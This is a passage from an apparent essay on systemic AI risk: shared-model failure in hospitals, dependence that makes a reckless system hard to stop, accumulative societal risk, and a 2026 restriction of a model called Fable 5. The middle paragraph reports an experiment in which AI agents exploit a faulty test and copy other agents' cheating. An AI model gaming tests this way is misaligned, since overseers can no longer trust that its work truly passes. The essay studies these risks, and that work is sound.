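The loss grows if neighbouring hospitals use the same system. A hospital whose schedule collapses can normally send patients elsewhere, but not if every hospital in the region fails at the same time. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls this a single-model systemic risk, in which one widely used model becomes a shared point of failure. *Expert Assessment* (2025) similarly warns about whole sectors relying on a few companies' models. Buying from different suppliers would help if their models didn't share the same faults. To check this, hospitals would need comparisons between models, which an environment-centred assessment tends to leave out.

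Surroundings can also change the failure rate itself. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which could see six neighbours' work, and planted one cheat in each network. Three rounds after agents first saw the cheat, 30% of them were cheating, compared with 12% in networks where honest agents posted warnings. In a separate experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too, so catching the first cheat was not enough to prevent more. However, every agent in the networks followed the rule on a second problem, and all the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test. Still, a company that measured one agent's cheating rate and assumed it would hold for a team of 200 could be badly wrong.

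Dependence also makes failures harder to reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that an organisation may keep both the legal authority and the physical means to stop a system but have no workable alternative to it. Its managers might then leave the system running even after learning that it was reckless. Independent backups and staff who still know the work would make it easier to stop the system, but they are expensive to maintain and look wasteful until something goes wrong. A small failure can therefore do some good by showing people what they depend on while they can still do something about it.

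The same reasoning applies to a whole society. In Kasirzadeh's theory of accumulative risk, a single agent's reckless act could be the shock that brings down a weakened society, while a society with working backups might have survived it with only brief disruption. An investigator would need the agent framing to explain the act and the environment framing to explain why it did so much damage.

Officials may also have to choose between the two kinds of risk. If American hospitals had been unable to work without Fable 5 when the government restricted it in June 2026, officials worried about its dangers would also have had to consider what 19 days without it would do to patients. They could not have learned the effect on patients by testing the model.
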